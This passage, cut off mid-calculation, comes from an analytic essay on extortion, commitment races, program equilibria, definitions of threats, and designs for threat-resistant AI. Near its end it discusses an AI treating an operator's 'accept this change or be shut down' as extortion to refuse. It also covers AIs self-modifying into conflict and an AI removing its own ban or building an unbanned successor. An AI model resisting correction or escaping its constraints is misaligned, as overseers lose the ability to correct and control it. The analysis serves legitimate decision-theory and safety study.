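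The Center for Reducing Suffering's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to press a button if he refuses, which would cost her $500 and him all his money. Unless she has committed to pressing it, she may well be bluffing.

Now suppose Alice can connect the button to a machine that presses it unless $1,000 arrives, and Bob can hand his account to a program that never pays. Neither can undo the step once they take it.

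| Who commits before learning what the other has done | What follows | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Alice leaves the machine off | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice | Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Both | The machine presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

If Alice knows that Bob cannot pay, she would lose $500 and gain nothing by starting the machine. If Bob knows that the machine is running, he pays $1,000 to avoid losing $10,000. If each commits without knowing that the other has, each would have been better off giving way, but neither can.

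Bob's commitment is weaker than Alice's because it helps him only by changing what she does. If she decides without knowing about it, refusing makes no difference when the machine is off and costs him an extra $9,000 when it is on. Alice can gain from her commitment while knowing almost nothing about Bob, as long as he learns about the machine in time and the chance that he then pays is more than one in three.

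According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can benefit from an irreversible commitment, like Alice's, that serves as a threat. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study a stronger kind of commitment, which can also depend on what other players have committed to. In their simplest example, one player has a coin and the other can trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the threat is empty, so the first player keeps the coin. If the second player can commit first to automatic annihilation unless she receives the coin, she gets it.

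They illustrate the stronger kind with Britain's letters of last resort, in which a new prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose the enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. Ordering retaliation, which ought to deter an attack, would then cause one. Similarly, Alice could set her machine to press the button as soon as Bob binds himself to refuse. Adopting a refusal policy after learning this would ruin him.

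Landis and Schwartzbach find that committing first is generally an advantage. They also show that if one player can profit from such a commitment, letting another player commit last does not remove that profit. Alice could demand far more than $1,000 if she were sure of committing first, because Bob would rather keep one dollar than none.

People can already make such commitments with smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain outside their creators' control, usually with publicly visible code. Landis and Schwartzbach examine two schemes for holding a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. In one, the seller can deploy a program that forces the buyer to dispute delivery of an item that did arrive, and so to lose a deposit.

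### When each side can read the other

If Alice and Bob can read each other's code and simulate each other perfectly, either may give way. Alice may leave Bob alone because she foresees that he would refuse, or Bob may give in because he foresees that she is committed to carrying out her threat. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the case has no obvious solution, and it is unclear whether better prediction on both sides favours the threatener or the target.

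The answer is hard to work out, as mutual simulation shows. Suppose that each program usually simulates the other and makes its best reply, but has a 1 per cent chance of acting on its opening position instead, so that the simulations end. Alice's opening position is to start the machine, and Bob's is to refuse.

A chain of simulations then lasts about 100 steps on average. If it ends with Alice starting the machine, every simulated Bob above that point pays and every simulated Alice starts the machine. If it ends with Bob refusing, every Alice leaves the machine off and every Bob refuses. The two endings are about equally likely, but Alice's program and Bob's program run separate chains. About a quarter of the time, her chain ends with Alice starting the machine and his ends with Bob refusing, so Bob loses everything.

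If only one side can read the other, being the better predictor may be a handicap. Suppose Bob can read Alice's code and she cannot read his. Alice can start the machine knowing that Bob will find out. If Bob binds himself to refuse, that won't stop her, because she can't see that he has done it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares the worse predictor's position to that of a player who moves first. Its example is an advanced AI that predicts people perfectly but is opaque to them.

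The same reasoning explains why the AI does well in Counterfactual Blackmail, where the researcher reads the AI but not the reverse. If the target simulates the threatener instead, simulation helps the threatener. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) mentions that the ability to simulate others can reduce welfare by making new threats possible. If Bob always simulates Alice and makes the best reply, she gains by becoming someone who will press the button.

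But this handicap depends on how Bob uses what he learns. If he gives the same answer whether or not he sees the machine running, Alice gains nothing from letting him see it. This deters her only if she knows he will do so, or at least suspects it strongly enough not to take the risk.

### Which outcomes are stable in a game between programs

Game theorists use *program games* to study agents that can read each other's decision procedures. Each player submits a program to act for them, and each program receives the other's code before choosing an action. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player would gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

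In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can cooperate if each submits a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. If either player submitted a different program, the other's would defect, so neither has a reason to change. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that this is fragile, because an extra comment in one program's code would make both defect.

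His alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough. This is counterintuitive because each one's cooperation depends on the other's, and Critch writes that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked all got it wrong at first. The result follows from a version of Löb's theorem, which says roughly that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement. Each FairBot's code guarantees that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation, so the proof exists. Unlike the copy-matching programs, FairBots can cooperate with programs written quite differently from themselves.

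These results depend on both players preferring cooperation to mutual defection. Alice and Bob have no such common aim, because Alice wants Bob to pay and Bob wants nothing to happen.

According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome the players' strategies can achieve, provided each player gets at least their *minimax* payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest amount the others can hold them to when they make their best reply.

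Bob's minimax payoff is $0, since Alice can press the button whatever he does. Alice's is $10,000, because the worst Bob can do to her is not pay. Both players get at least their minimax payoff if no money changes hands, and also if Bob pays $1,000, so the stable outcomes include extortion.

Two simple programs sustain this outcome. Alice's program presses the button unless Bob submits a particular program that pays hers. Bob submits that program, which pays only if it recognises Alice's. If Bob changes his program he loses everything, and if Alice changes hers she loses the $1,000. Relying on exact text is fragile, which is a problem for cooperators but not for Alice, because she can dictate the text that Bob must submit. Landis and Schwartzbach make this point about smart contracts, where a threatener can succeed without analysing what the victim's program means.

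Stability is a very weak test. It even allows an outcome in which Bob pays $1,000 and Alice destroys the rest of his money anyway. Suppose her program always presses the button, and his pays only that program. He cannot get more than $0 against her program, and if she switched to another, she would lose the payment and get at most $10,000 instead of $10,500. Nobody would expect sensible players to choose these programs, but the theorem does not exclude them.

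If Alice and Bob instead chose at the same time, with no programs and no way to commit, peace would be the only equilibrium. Pressing the button costs Alice $500 whatever Bob does, and paying costs Bob $1,000 whatever Alice does. Visible code therefore makes extortion a possible equilibrium, just as it makes cooperation one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Which stable outcome the players reach depends on which programs they submit, and the theorem doesn't predict that.

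### The race to commit

If the advantage goes to whoever commits first, both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could lead AI systems into disaster. He focuses on agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, and so ignore whether someone's bad behavior created their current options. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and "cowards" because they will give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough.

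He compares their situation to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both do so at once, they crash. Who counts as "first" depends on what each agent has learned, and clock time matters only indirectly. An AI built years after Alice started her machine could still be first if she had anticipated its policy and it had never considered hers.

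The race can happen even if no one wants to extort anyone. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. They have adopted slightly different standards of fair division, so each regards some of the other's reasonable requests as bullying. When they meet years later, they end up at war. This matters for refusal policies because an AI that binds itself to refuse threats has to decide in advance what it will count as a threat.

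Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents who foresee this problem may not make better commitments. They would benefit as a group from learning more before committing, but each gains by committing earlier, while it still knows too little to choose well. He responds to the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people by suggesting that AIs may differ. They can make drastic commitments by altering their code, others can verify those commitments more easily, and some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. He contrasts this with a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Her threat was harmless because she could not bind herself to carry it out.

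Kokotajlo presents this as a possibility worth preparing for, but says he is not certain that it is a big problem. He doesn't estimate how often two AIs would each commit without knowing whether the other had. In Alice and Bob's case, there would be a race only if Alice thought Bob had a fair chance of backing down.

### Can both sides avoid a collision?

An agent can think as long as it likes if it avoids learning what the other side has committed to. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that this removes most of the pressure to hurry. Both sides would choose their demands without simulating each other, and each would try to pick one compatible with the other's.

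They might still misjudge slightly, so the post proposes graduated penalties. Suppose two agents divide a pie and each claims 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, which is 4 points short of 51, so each loses 2 points beyond the cut to 49. Together they lose 6 per cent of the pie, whereas an all-or-nothing threat would have destroyed all of it.

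The post's writer gave this solution a 75 per cent chance of working but reported a possibly fatal flaw three days later. Bob could do better by adding an exception to his refusal policy and paying any threatener who committed to her threat before she knew about the exception. The exception does not seem to encourage threats, because it applies only to people it could not have influenced. But if targets reason this way, threateners who commit in ignorance get paid, which restarts the race to commit first.

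A commenter replied that refusing someone like Alice punishes her earlier decision to start the machine. If targets reliably refuse, fewer people will make that decision, even if the machine cannot respond. The post's writer thought this might be right. The argument would require Alice's decision to depend on how Bob reasons, though she cannot simulate him. That seems possible if she can foresee the general kind of policy agents like him adopt.

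A UDT agent in Bob's place chooses the policy that would have looked best before he learned about the machine, so his choice also depends on why Alice started it. If she started it because she expected agents like Bob to pay, a policy of refusing would have stopped her, so he refuses. If she would have started it regardless of his policy, refusing prevents nothing and costs him $9,000 more than paying, so he pays. If he cannot tell which case he is in, he has to weigh them using the threshold formula for imperfect predictors.

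So under UDT, Bob does not always refuse a threatener who has committed first. His choice depends on his initial beliefs about threateners, which may be wrong because he formed them before he had much evidence. Alice may also be updateless. She may start out believing that most targets pay, which could make binding herself her best policy, while Bob starts out believing that most threateners predict well, which makes refusing his. Both can follow UDT correctly and still end up in the last row of the table.

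Becoming updateless is also part of the race. Kokotajlo compares it to making many commitments at once, which gives agents a reason to do it as early as possible. A real agent can't work out every consequence first, so it has to decide how long to think before it commits. Kokotajlo recalls that when he first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He says he is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

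*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that updateless reasoning might instead restrain Alice. Before she knew her position, she was as likely to be a target as a threatener. If other agents decide as she does, a policy of extortion would gain her $1,000 as often as it cost her $1,000, and each refusal would cost the two sides $10,500 in total. She would do better with a policy of never extorting anyone. The argument depends on a strong correlation between her choice and other agents' choices, and it loses its force if she assigns the two positions unequal probabilities from the start.

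Designers can influence the race by controlling what each side can learn. Duclaux and colleagues treat a program's information about its opponent as something a designer controls, and in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. Blackmail calls for more selective disclosure. Bob wants Alice to see that he will refuse before she starts the machine, and he doesn't want his answer to depend on whether he has seen it running. A designer who wants the benefit of refusal therefore has reason to settle and publish an AI's policy before threateners commit and before the AI studies what they have done.

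### Threateners who do not look

Publishing the policy has no effect on someone who never reads it. If Alice threatens everyone she can reach without trying to predict them, refusing does not make Bob less likely to receive a demand. Leaving aside the effect on future threateners, refusing is then better only if she carries out fewer than one in ten of the threats people refuse.

A threatener who predicts badly is almost as dangerous. If Alice always follows through and predicts payers and refusers equally well, then by the threshold formula, refusing is better for Bob only if she is right more than about 91 per cent of the time. If she is right 70 per cent of the time, refusing costs him $3,000 on average and paying costs $700. Committing to refuse before she makes her forecast does not help him if she misreads his policy.

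A target can safely ignore some threateners who do not predict. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that an agent that follows pure CDT may be unable to commit to carrying out a threat. Once Bob had refused, such an agent would see no benefit in spending $500. But Bob needs some reason to believe that Alice is such an agent and that she has not connected the button to a machine.

The April 2025 post argues that agents too simple to negotiate will have little power, since they are either stupid or tools made by more intelligent agents. If someone built such an agent, it matters whether the builder considered how targets would respond. A program that sends the same ransom demand to every AI may predict nothing, even though its programmer expected enough victims to pay. The programmer might not have written it if most AIs refused, though one AI's refusal would hardly have affected that decision.

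Bob may also face several threateners at once. If ten people each demanded $1,000, paying them all would take everything he owns, so it would be no better than refusing them all. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests that such competition makes threats less effective, because it gives targets more reason to refuse everyone. But it also raises the chance that someone carries out a threat, since the target cannot satisfy them all.

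Because refusal cannot prevent these losses, designers also have reason to limit the damage when someone carries out a threat.

### Threatening the threatener

Bob can make threats less attractive by preparing to retaliate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives him a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, the effect is the same as if he had no button and hers cost her $2,500 and him $11,000. (This assumes that his balance can go below zero.)

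| | Without Bob's button | With Bob's button |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Alice if she carries out the threat | $500 | $2,500 |
| Cost to Bob | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Alice's possible gain for each dollar she risks | $2.00 | $0.40 |
| Harm to Bob for each dollar it costs Alice | $20.00 | $4.40 |
| Chance of payment at which Alice breaks even | 33% | 71% |

The essay treats both ratios in the table as measures of how workable extortion is, and both fall sharply. Alice now has five times as much to lose, so she needs to be much surer that Bob will pay.

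The counterthreat alone does not make refusal safe. If half of Alice's possible targets would pay, half would refuse, and all of them have a button like Bob's, she can threaten two refusers for every five payers without losing money. Before, she could threaten two for every payer. But refusing is better for Bob only if she threatens refusers less than one eleventh as often as payers. Her own caution would protect him only if he could cost her about $11,000, as much as he stands to lose himself.

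Bob's threat to retaliate also has to be credible. Once Alice has destroyed his money, pressing his button costs him another $1,000 and recovers nothing. Alice had the same problem before she had a machine, and Bob can solve it as she did, by committing in advance. The essay suggests that people may find this easier than committing to extortion, because it is retaliation. But if Alice's machine is already running when Bob sets up his own, and he refuses to pay, she ends up with $7,500 and he owes $1,000.

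Bob could go further and punish anyone who threatens him, even if they never follow through. That might deter bluffers as well, but it would lead to more fights, especially if he and Alice disagreed about what counts as a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* warns that others may be unable to tell whether someone is preparing counterthreats or preparing to extort them. If Alice mistakes Bob's button for the start of an attack, she has a reason to connect her own button to the machine before he is ready.

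## What separates a threat from an offer or a fair penalty?

An AI that refuses to give in to threats can mistake an ordinary bargain for a threat. In an online discussion of updateless decision theory, one participant thought it was obviously right to ignore all blackmail but accept offers of mutually useful trade. The participant admitted not knowing how to derive this policy, because it relied on parts of the theory that nobody had worked out. An AI can't follow the policy without a test that distinguishes blackmail from trade.

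### Two deals with the same payoffs

Payoffs alone do not supply the test. With Alice's button, Bob had to choose between paying her $1,000 and losing everything he owned.

Now suppose there is no button. Alice has $10,000, and Bob has no money but keeps $10,000 worth of fruit in her barn. The fruit will rot unless Alice drives it to market, which she will do only if Bob pays her $1,000. The drive would cost her nothing, but clearing out rotten fruit would cost her $500. If Bob pays, Alice ends with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he refuses, she ends with $9,500 and he ends with nothing. These outcomes are the same as with the button, yet most people would call the first deal extortion and the second a fair price for transport.

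*Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the general point that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. The two cases differ in what would have happened if Alice had proposed nothing. Bob would have kept his $10,000 in the first case and lost his fruit in the second. The essay therefore defines its terms by comparison with a *default*:

- An offer of trade proposes changes that leave both sides better off than the default.
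- Extortion threatens to leave the target worse off than the default unless the target hands something over. Carrying out the threat usually costs the threatener something, or at least gains her nothing.
- Retaliation harms both sides, but only in response to something harmful or uncooperative that the other side did.

According to *Coercive Offers*, Steiner put a similar idea into symbols in 1975. Let *a* be the value to the target of accepting, *b* the value of refusing, and *n* the value of what would have happened without the proposal. An offer has *a* > *b* = *n*, and a threat has *n* > *a* > *b*. In both of Bob's cases, *a* is $9,000 and *b* is 0, but *n* is $10,000 with the button and 0 with the fruit.

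Steiner also allowed for a mixture, the "throffer", where *a* > *n* > *b*. Suppose Alice threatens to press the button but also promises that, if Bob pays, she will mend his roof, which is worth $2,000 to him. Accepting leaves him with $11,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry counts such mixtures as threats, because refusing leaves the target worse off than normal. An AI in Bob's place that refused all throffers could still get the $1,000 gain if mending the roof costs Alice less than $1,000. She would then profit from offering the repair for the same payment without the threat, and she has a reason to do that if she knows that the AI ignores threats.

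### Three candidates for the default

*n* describes what would have happened if Alice had left Bob alone. This is difficult to determine because she didn't. People have suggested at least three ways to do it. Bob could ask what Alice would have done if he had never existed, if she had been unable to communicate with him, or if she had expected him to refuse.

Suppose a stream runs across Alice's land to Bob's farm, and losing it would cost him $10,000. Alice can divert it for $500. She tells him that she will do so unless he pays her $1,000. The answer depends on why she would divert it:

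| Why Alice would divert the stream | If Bob had never existed | If she could not communicate with him | If she expected him to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to make Bob pay | Stream runs: threat | Stream runs: threat | Stream runs: threat |
| To sell the water for $800 | Diverted: offer | Diverted: offer | Diverted: offer |
| Because she hates Bob | Stream runs: threat | Diverted: offer | Diverted: offer |
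| To frighten other neighbours into paying | Stream runs: threat | Stream runs: threat | Diverted: offer |

The first two rows are easy to classify. In the second, Alice would make $300 by selling the water, so Bob is outbidding another buyer. In the third, she would divert the stream out of spite whether or not she could ask for money, and paying her is the only way to save the farm. In the fourth, she wants to make an example of someone who refuses. She can't do that without first making a demand, but she would make one even if she knew Bob would turn it down.

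The default based on Bob's existence works badly when people have ordinary reasons to act against each other. If Alice opened a shop next to Bob's because he had attracted customers, her offer to sell it to him would count as a threat under this default.

The second default has a counterpart in law. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, argues that threatening a lawful act is unlawfully coercive only when the threat is "contrived", meaning that the person would not have carried out the act if no threat had been possible. This test addresses what lawyers call the paradox of blackmail. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) gives the example of someone who demands money from a celebrity to keep quiet about an affair. Revealing the affair or selling the information may be legal, yet most people think the demand should be a crime. Under Elhauge's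 test, the demand is unlawfully coercive only if the person would not have revealed the affair had they been unable to threaten the celebrity.

The third default is closest to an AI's reason for refusing, which is to change what the threatener expects. One suggestion from the online discussions bases a definition on this reason. A proposal is extortion if the target is better off when others know it will refuse, and trade if the target is better off when others know it will accept.

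This definition makes "refuse extortion" correct almost automatically, and the hard part is working out which proposals count as extortion. One sceptic suggested that the feeling of being blackmailed may be how people experience having already concluded that they should not cooperate. An AI would still need some way to reach that conclusion. It would also need to know how likely a mistake is, because under the threshold formula it is sometimes better to pay a real extortionist whose predictions are poor.

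The fourth row of the table shows another gap. If only Bob refuses, Alice diverts his stream, and his frightened neighbours pay her. If they would all refuse, ruining Bob would frighten nobody, so she would have no reason to make her proposal. Whether it is a threat therefore depends on whether Bob is deciding only for himself or, in effect, for everyone who reasons as he does.

### Nozick's baseline

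Philosophers were arguing about the default, which they call the baseline, long before decision theorists needed one for AI. Most of their work builds on Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Nozick compared a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A robber's victim would normally keep both money and life, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent's customer doesn't normally get free holidays, so the agent makes no one worse off by withholding one.

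Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on his essay, describes his example of a company whose workers are about to vote on joining a union. The employer is making a threat if he would rather stay in business but commits to closing if the union wins, in order to influence the vote. He is giving a warning if he would rather close than deal with a union and only wants the workers to know. People disagree about an employer who would close anyway but announces it in the hope of changing votes. By the third default, he is giving a warning, because he would close even if he expected the workers to ignore him.

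"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and Nozick's best-known example shows the difference. A slave owner beats a slave every day for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day he promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

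Usual behaviour is a poor guide in commerce too. A second handout from the same course, also called *Coercion* (2026), reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but has only made them a poorer offer. Michael Gorr proposed using people's preferences to settle every case, but this works no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people would like to be paid without working and to have free electricity, so a power company's ordinary warning that it will cut off customers who don't pay would count as coercive.

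Alan Wertheimer preferred to use a moral baseline in every case, so that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be. Often this means that the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. The threat is coercive if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This test gives sensible answers about robbers and power companies, but an AI could use it only if it already knew what everyone was entitled to.

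Philosophers and AI designers also want the baseline for different purposes. Kiener's *Coercion* explains that much of the philosophical debate is about whether a threat makes someone's consent invalid or reduces their blame. Answering these questions doesn't settle whether the person should have refused. The slave in Nozick's example is coerced on any reasonable view, but the owner beats the slave every day and will do so today if the slave refuses, so refusing this one proposal may not protect the slave from anything. An AI that refused every proposal that was coercive in the moral sense would sometimes suffer harm that its refusal could not prevent.

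### Harm that begins before the demand

A threatener can exploit a default by changing the situation before she makes her proposal. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the virus is already out when the AI reads the message. If the AI takes that moment as its starting point, the researcher is proposing to prevent a $150 million loss for $100 million. In Steiner's notation, *b* and *n* would then both be −$150 million, so the proposal would count as an offer. To recognise the threat, the AI has to use a starting point before she released the virus.

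The same problem comes up in a much-discussed example in which a powerful AI creates a billion beings, tortures them and then offers to stop in exchange for a concession. If it started the torture to get the concession, the other side should refuse, because a reputation for refusing would have removed the AI's reason to start. If it started because it enjoys torture, its offer to stop is a trade that leaves both sides better off, however repugnant the deal may be.

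That distinction gives threateners an incentive to become cruel. Alice could train herself to enjoy ruining Bob. She would then divert his stream even without hope of payment, and her demand would look like an offer. Bob can ask whether she would have acquired this taste if she had expected people like him to refuse. If not, the taste is part of the threat. But someone could have acquired a taste for cruelty long before the demand, or inherited it from a designer who expected it to be profitable. There is no rule for how far back to look, and an AI will rarely have reliable evidence about the distant past.

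David Zimmerman's work on coercive offers suggests a way to limit what counts as a threat. He imagines a destitute person on an island who accepts a job for a pittance. If the employer has been stopping people from building boats to leave, Zimmerman compares the job with what the worker could have had without that interference. An AI using this test would compare a proposal with the position it would have been in if the other party had not weakened it, but would still count misfortunes that had other causes. An employer who merely finds someone destitute may be exploiting them, but he did not create the need he profits from. Whether to reject his terms as unfair is a question about how to divide the gains from a bargain.

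When motives are hidden, one practical clue is whether someone would lose by doing the harm. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) observed that carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, which makes threats hard to believe. If diverting the stream would cost Alice $500 and she has no buyer for the water, she probably wouldn't do it without hope of payment. The clue can mislead, though, because people who retaliate for a wrong, and courts that punish one, also accept losses to do harm.

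### Retaliation and fines

Suppose Bob carelessly destroys Alice's fence, which costs her $1,000, and she threatens to press her button unless he pays for the damage. She would not press it if she had expected him to refuse, so under the third default this is a threat like any other.

The difference is that Bob acted first. If he is known for refusing to pay for damage, his neighbours will keep him off their land or decline to deal with him. A policy of paying for damage may therefore be worth more to him than $1,000, while a policy of paying extortionists attracts more of them. An AI that chooses whole policies can take this into account if it compares them from a point before the fence was broken. It also needs evidence that it did the damage, or extortionists will make false accusations. If Alice demands $5,000 for a $1,000 fence, only $1,000 of that is compensation.

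*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a similar explanation for why people accept proportionate retaliation but condemn extortion. Most agents are worse off if extortion is possible, whereas the prospect of retaliation can keep people cooperating. The essay applies the same reasoning to laws that punish people who fail to help in an emergency. A complete egoist would not help by default, so the penalty technically fits the definition of extortion. But the average person gains from living under such a law, and one could equally describe the law as a trade in which everyone agrees to help each other.

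A fine is an especially hard case for the third default. Suppose a regulator requires every trading AI to pay $10,000 for an audit and fines those that refuse $1 million. It applies the rule to everyone without predicting how they will respond. A single AI that refused would still be fined, so it should pay for the audit. But if thousands of AIs run the same program, they will either all refuse or all pay, and the regulator might have abandoned the rule if it had foreseen mass refusal. The copies would then have the same reason to defy the law as to defy a blackmailer, even if the law is a good one. AIs that are better at acting as a group could treat more legal penalties as extortion.

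An AI can avoid this result by asking whether the average agent benefits from a rule, provided it judges honestly. An AI that wanted to avoid the audit might persuade itself that the rule was harmful. Wertheimer's baseline also separates just fines from robbery, although the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that moral accounts like his have trouble explaining how coercion by the law could be justified. Kiener mentions the opposing view, that a police officer who orders someone to drop a gun or be shot is using coercion legitimately. This view may suit designers better, because it allows an AI to recognise something as a threat and still comply.

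### The two ways to refuse wrongly

An AI built to refuse threats can err by turning down a useful bargain that it takes for extortion, or by defying a legitimate penalty.

The first mistake can be expensive. If Bob takes Alice's transport charge for a threat, he saves $1,000 but loses $10,000 worth of fruit. Suppose he can't tell whether the proposals he receives are trades or extortion. Accepting a trade gains him $9,000, while paying an extortionist costs him $1,000. Even if every extortionist would leave him alone when she expected a refusal, he does better to accept every proposal unless more than 90 per cent are extortion. But that proportion would rise once extortionists learned that he accepted unclear proposals, because they would make theirs unclear.

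Defying a legitimate penalty can harm others besides the AI. A trading AI that refuses an audit may lose $1 million of its owner's money, and if enough AIs refuse, the public loses whatever protection the audits gave. An AI that considers only its own payoff would ignore the public's loss and count successful defiance as a gain.

Correction by the people responsible for an AI raises the same problem. Kiener reports that many people see nothing coercive in an employer telling a worker to do the job or be fired, but do if he demands sex on the same terms. An operator who tells an AI to accept a change to its program or be shut down seems closer to the first employer. Yet shutting the AI down might leave her worse off, and she might not have mentioned it if she had foreseen that the AI would resist. By the third default, she is then making a threat, and the AI would gain by being known to refuse.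 A designer who wants the AI to accept correction therefore can't rely on a test for extortion based on what the AI itself gains or loses, and must also give weight to the operator's authority.

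## How could resistance to threats be built into an AI?

Designers could make an AI resist threats by choosing how it decides, what it may never do, what it wants, or what outsiders can learn about it. The table compares six designs in the virus case, assuming that each is part of the AI's original code. The last column gives the owner's loss if the researcher makes her threat anyway, whether by mistake or because she committed herself first, and carries it out if the AI refuses.

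| Design | Does it prevent Retro Blackmail? | Owner's loss if the threat comes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A decision rule that refuses | Yes | $150 million |
| A fixed ban on paying | Yes, if the AI cannot lift the ban | $150 million |
| Values that make paying unattractive | Yes | $150 million |
| Paying only some of the time | Yes, if the AI cannot change the odds | $125 million on average, if it pays half the time |
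| A surrogate goal | No | $100 million if it pays, nothing if it refuses |
| Secret code | Only until the code leaks | $100 million or $150 million |

### A decision rule that refuses

An AI that follows UDT or FDT refuses in Retro Blackmail because it supposes that the researcher's copy gives the same answer as it does. But if it has good evidence that the threatener sends the same demand to everyone, it can pay her and save $50 million. It has to be careful about such evidence, because believing anyone who claims not to have read its code would attract people who make that claim.

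Nobody has a reliable way to give this rule to a system that learns its behaviour from data. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the philosophical literature has little guidance on how to build an agent that follows even EDT. They cite a 2021 finding that one common type of reinforcement learner (a program that learns from rewards) behaves more like a CDT agent. Other researchers have found learning methods that produce behaviour closer to EDT, but Conitzer and Oesterheld call this work preliminary.

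A less ambitious option is to have the AI reason causally about whole policies. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* proposes a rule of this kind for AI systems because it accounts for predictors and simulations. Such a rule is enough to resist Counterfactual Blackmail but not, in general, Retro Blackmail.

### Bans that no threat can lift

A fixed prohibition stops the AI from doing something no matter what anyone offers or threatens. It works best for acts that the AI should never perform anyway, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The AI doesn't have to tell threats from offers, because it refuses either way, or estimate how well the threatener can predict its behavior.

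Money is harder to protect this way. A trading AI makes payments all day, so a ban can cover only payments made under threat, and the AI again needs a test for what counts as a threat. A threatener can also demand something the ban doesn't cover.

In Retro Blackmail, the ban fails if the AI can remove it. A CDT agent would delete the ban after the theft for the same reason it rejects the patch, unless it was certain that the researcher's copy would keep the ban. The researcher would foresee this and release the virus.

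The ban therefore also has to stop the AI from removing it. Even that may not be enough, because an AI that still rates paying as the better choice has a reason to look for ways around the ban. It might build a successor without the ban, or persuade its owner to send the money.

An absolute ban makes the AI refuse even when refusing is likely to lead to a worse outcome. For example, someone who has never looked at the AI's code might demand a forbidden act, threaten something far worse, and carry out the threat when the AI refuses. The designer has to decide beforehand that the forbidden act is bad enough, or such threats rare enough, to accept that outcome.

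### Values that make giving in unattractive

Schwarz would build an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) but is too proud to give in to threats. In his example, a blackmail victim can expose the blackmailer only by revealing his own secret too. He refuses to pay if he would rather have both of them exposed than give in.

How vengeful the agent has to be depends on how much the threatener can lose. Let C be what it costs her to carry out the threat, and suppose the agent values each dollar she loses at *s* dollars of its own, and dislikes each dollar she gains by the same amount. Refusing is then worth −L + *s*C and paying is worth −D − *s*D, so the agent refuses if

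*s* > (L − D)/(C + D).

In the virus case, the AI has to value each dollar the researcher loses at more than 20 cents. In Mechanical Blackmail, the figure is almost $1. Alice's button costs her only $500 to press, so Bob has to value each dollar she loses at more than $6.

An AI that was always spiteful would be dangerous. If it valued each dollar Alice lost at $6, it would spend $5 of its own money to make her lose $1. Designers would have to limit its spite to people who make threats, which again requires a test for what counts as a threat.

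One advantage of values over a ban is that the AI has no wish to remove them. When it considers becoming more compliant after the theft, it judges the change by its current values, which rank a future self that pays the researcher $100 million below one that refuses and makes her lose $150 million. The AI therefore stays as it is, and the researcher can work this out from the original code. This works only if the AI objects to the payment itself. If it only disliked feeling humiliated, it could delete that feeling and pay.

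Schwarz accepts that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but says such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. That is less reassuring for software, because people copy it all the time.

When the researcher releases the virus anyway, a vengeful AI may be satisfied that she has suffered too, but its owner is still $150 million poorer. The AI also refuses threateners who don't predict its response, because it doesn't consider whether refusing could have prevented the threat.

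### Giving in only some of the time

Randomising its responses can help an AI deter a blackmailer who has a lot to lose, and it can also discourage unfair bargains. The AI only has to refuse unfair offers often enough that the other side would do better by making a fair one.

Take a game of Chicken in which each driver gets −100 if they crash and 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. The drivers could fairly toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 2 on average. Suppose one driver refuses the coin toss and commits herself to driving straight on. If the other swerves with probability *q*, she expects

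5*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 105*q* − 100.

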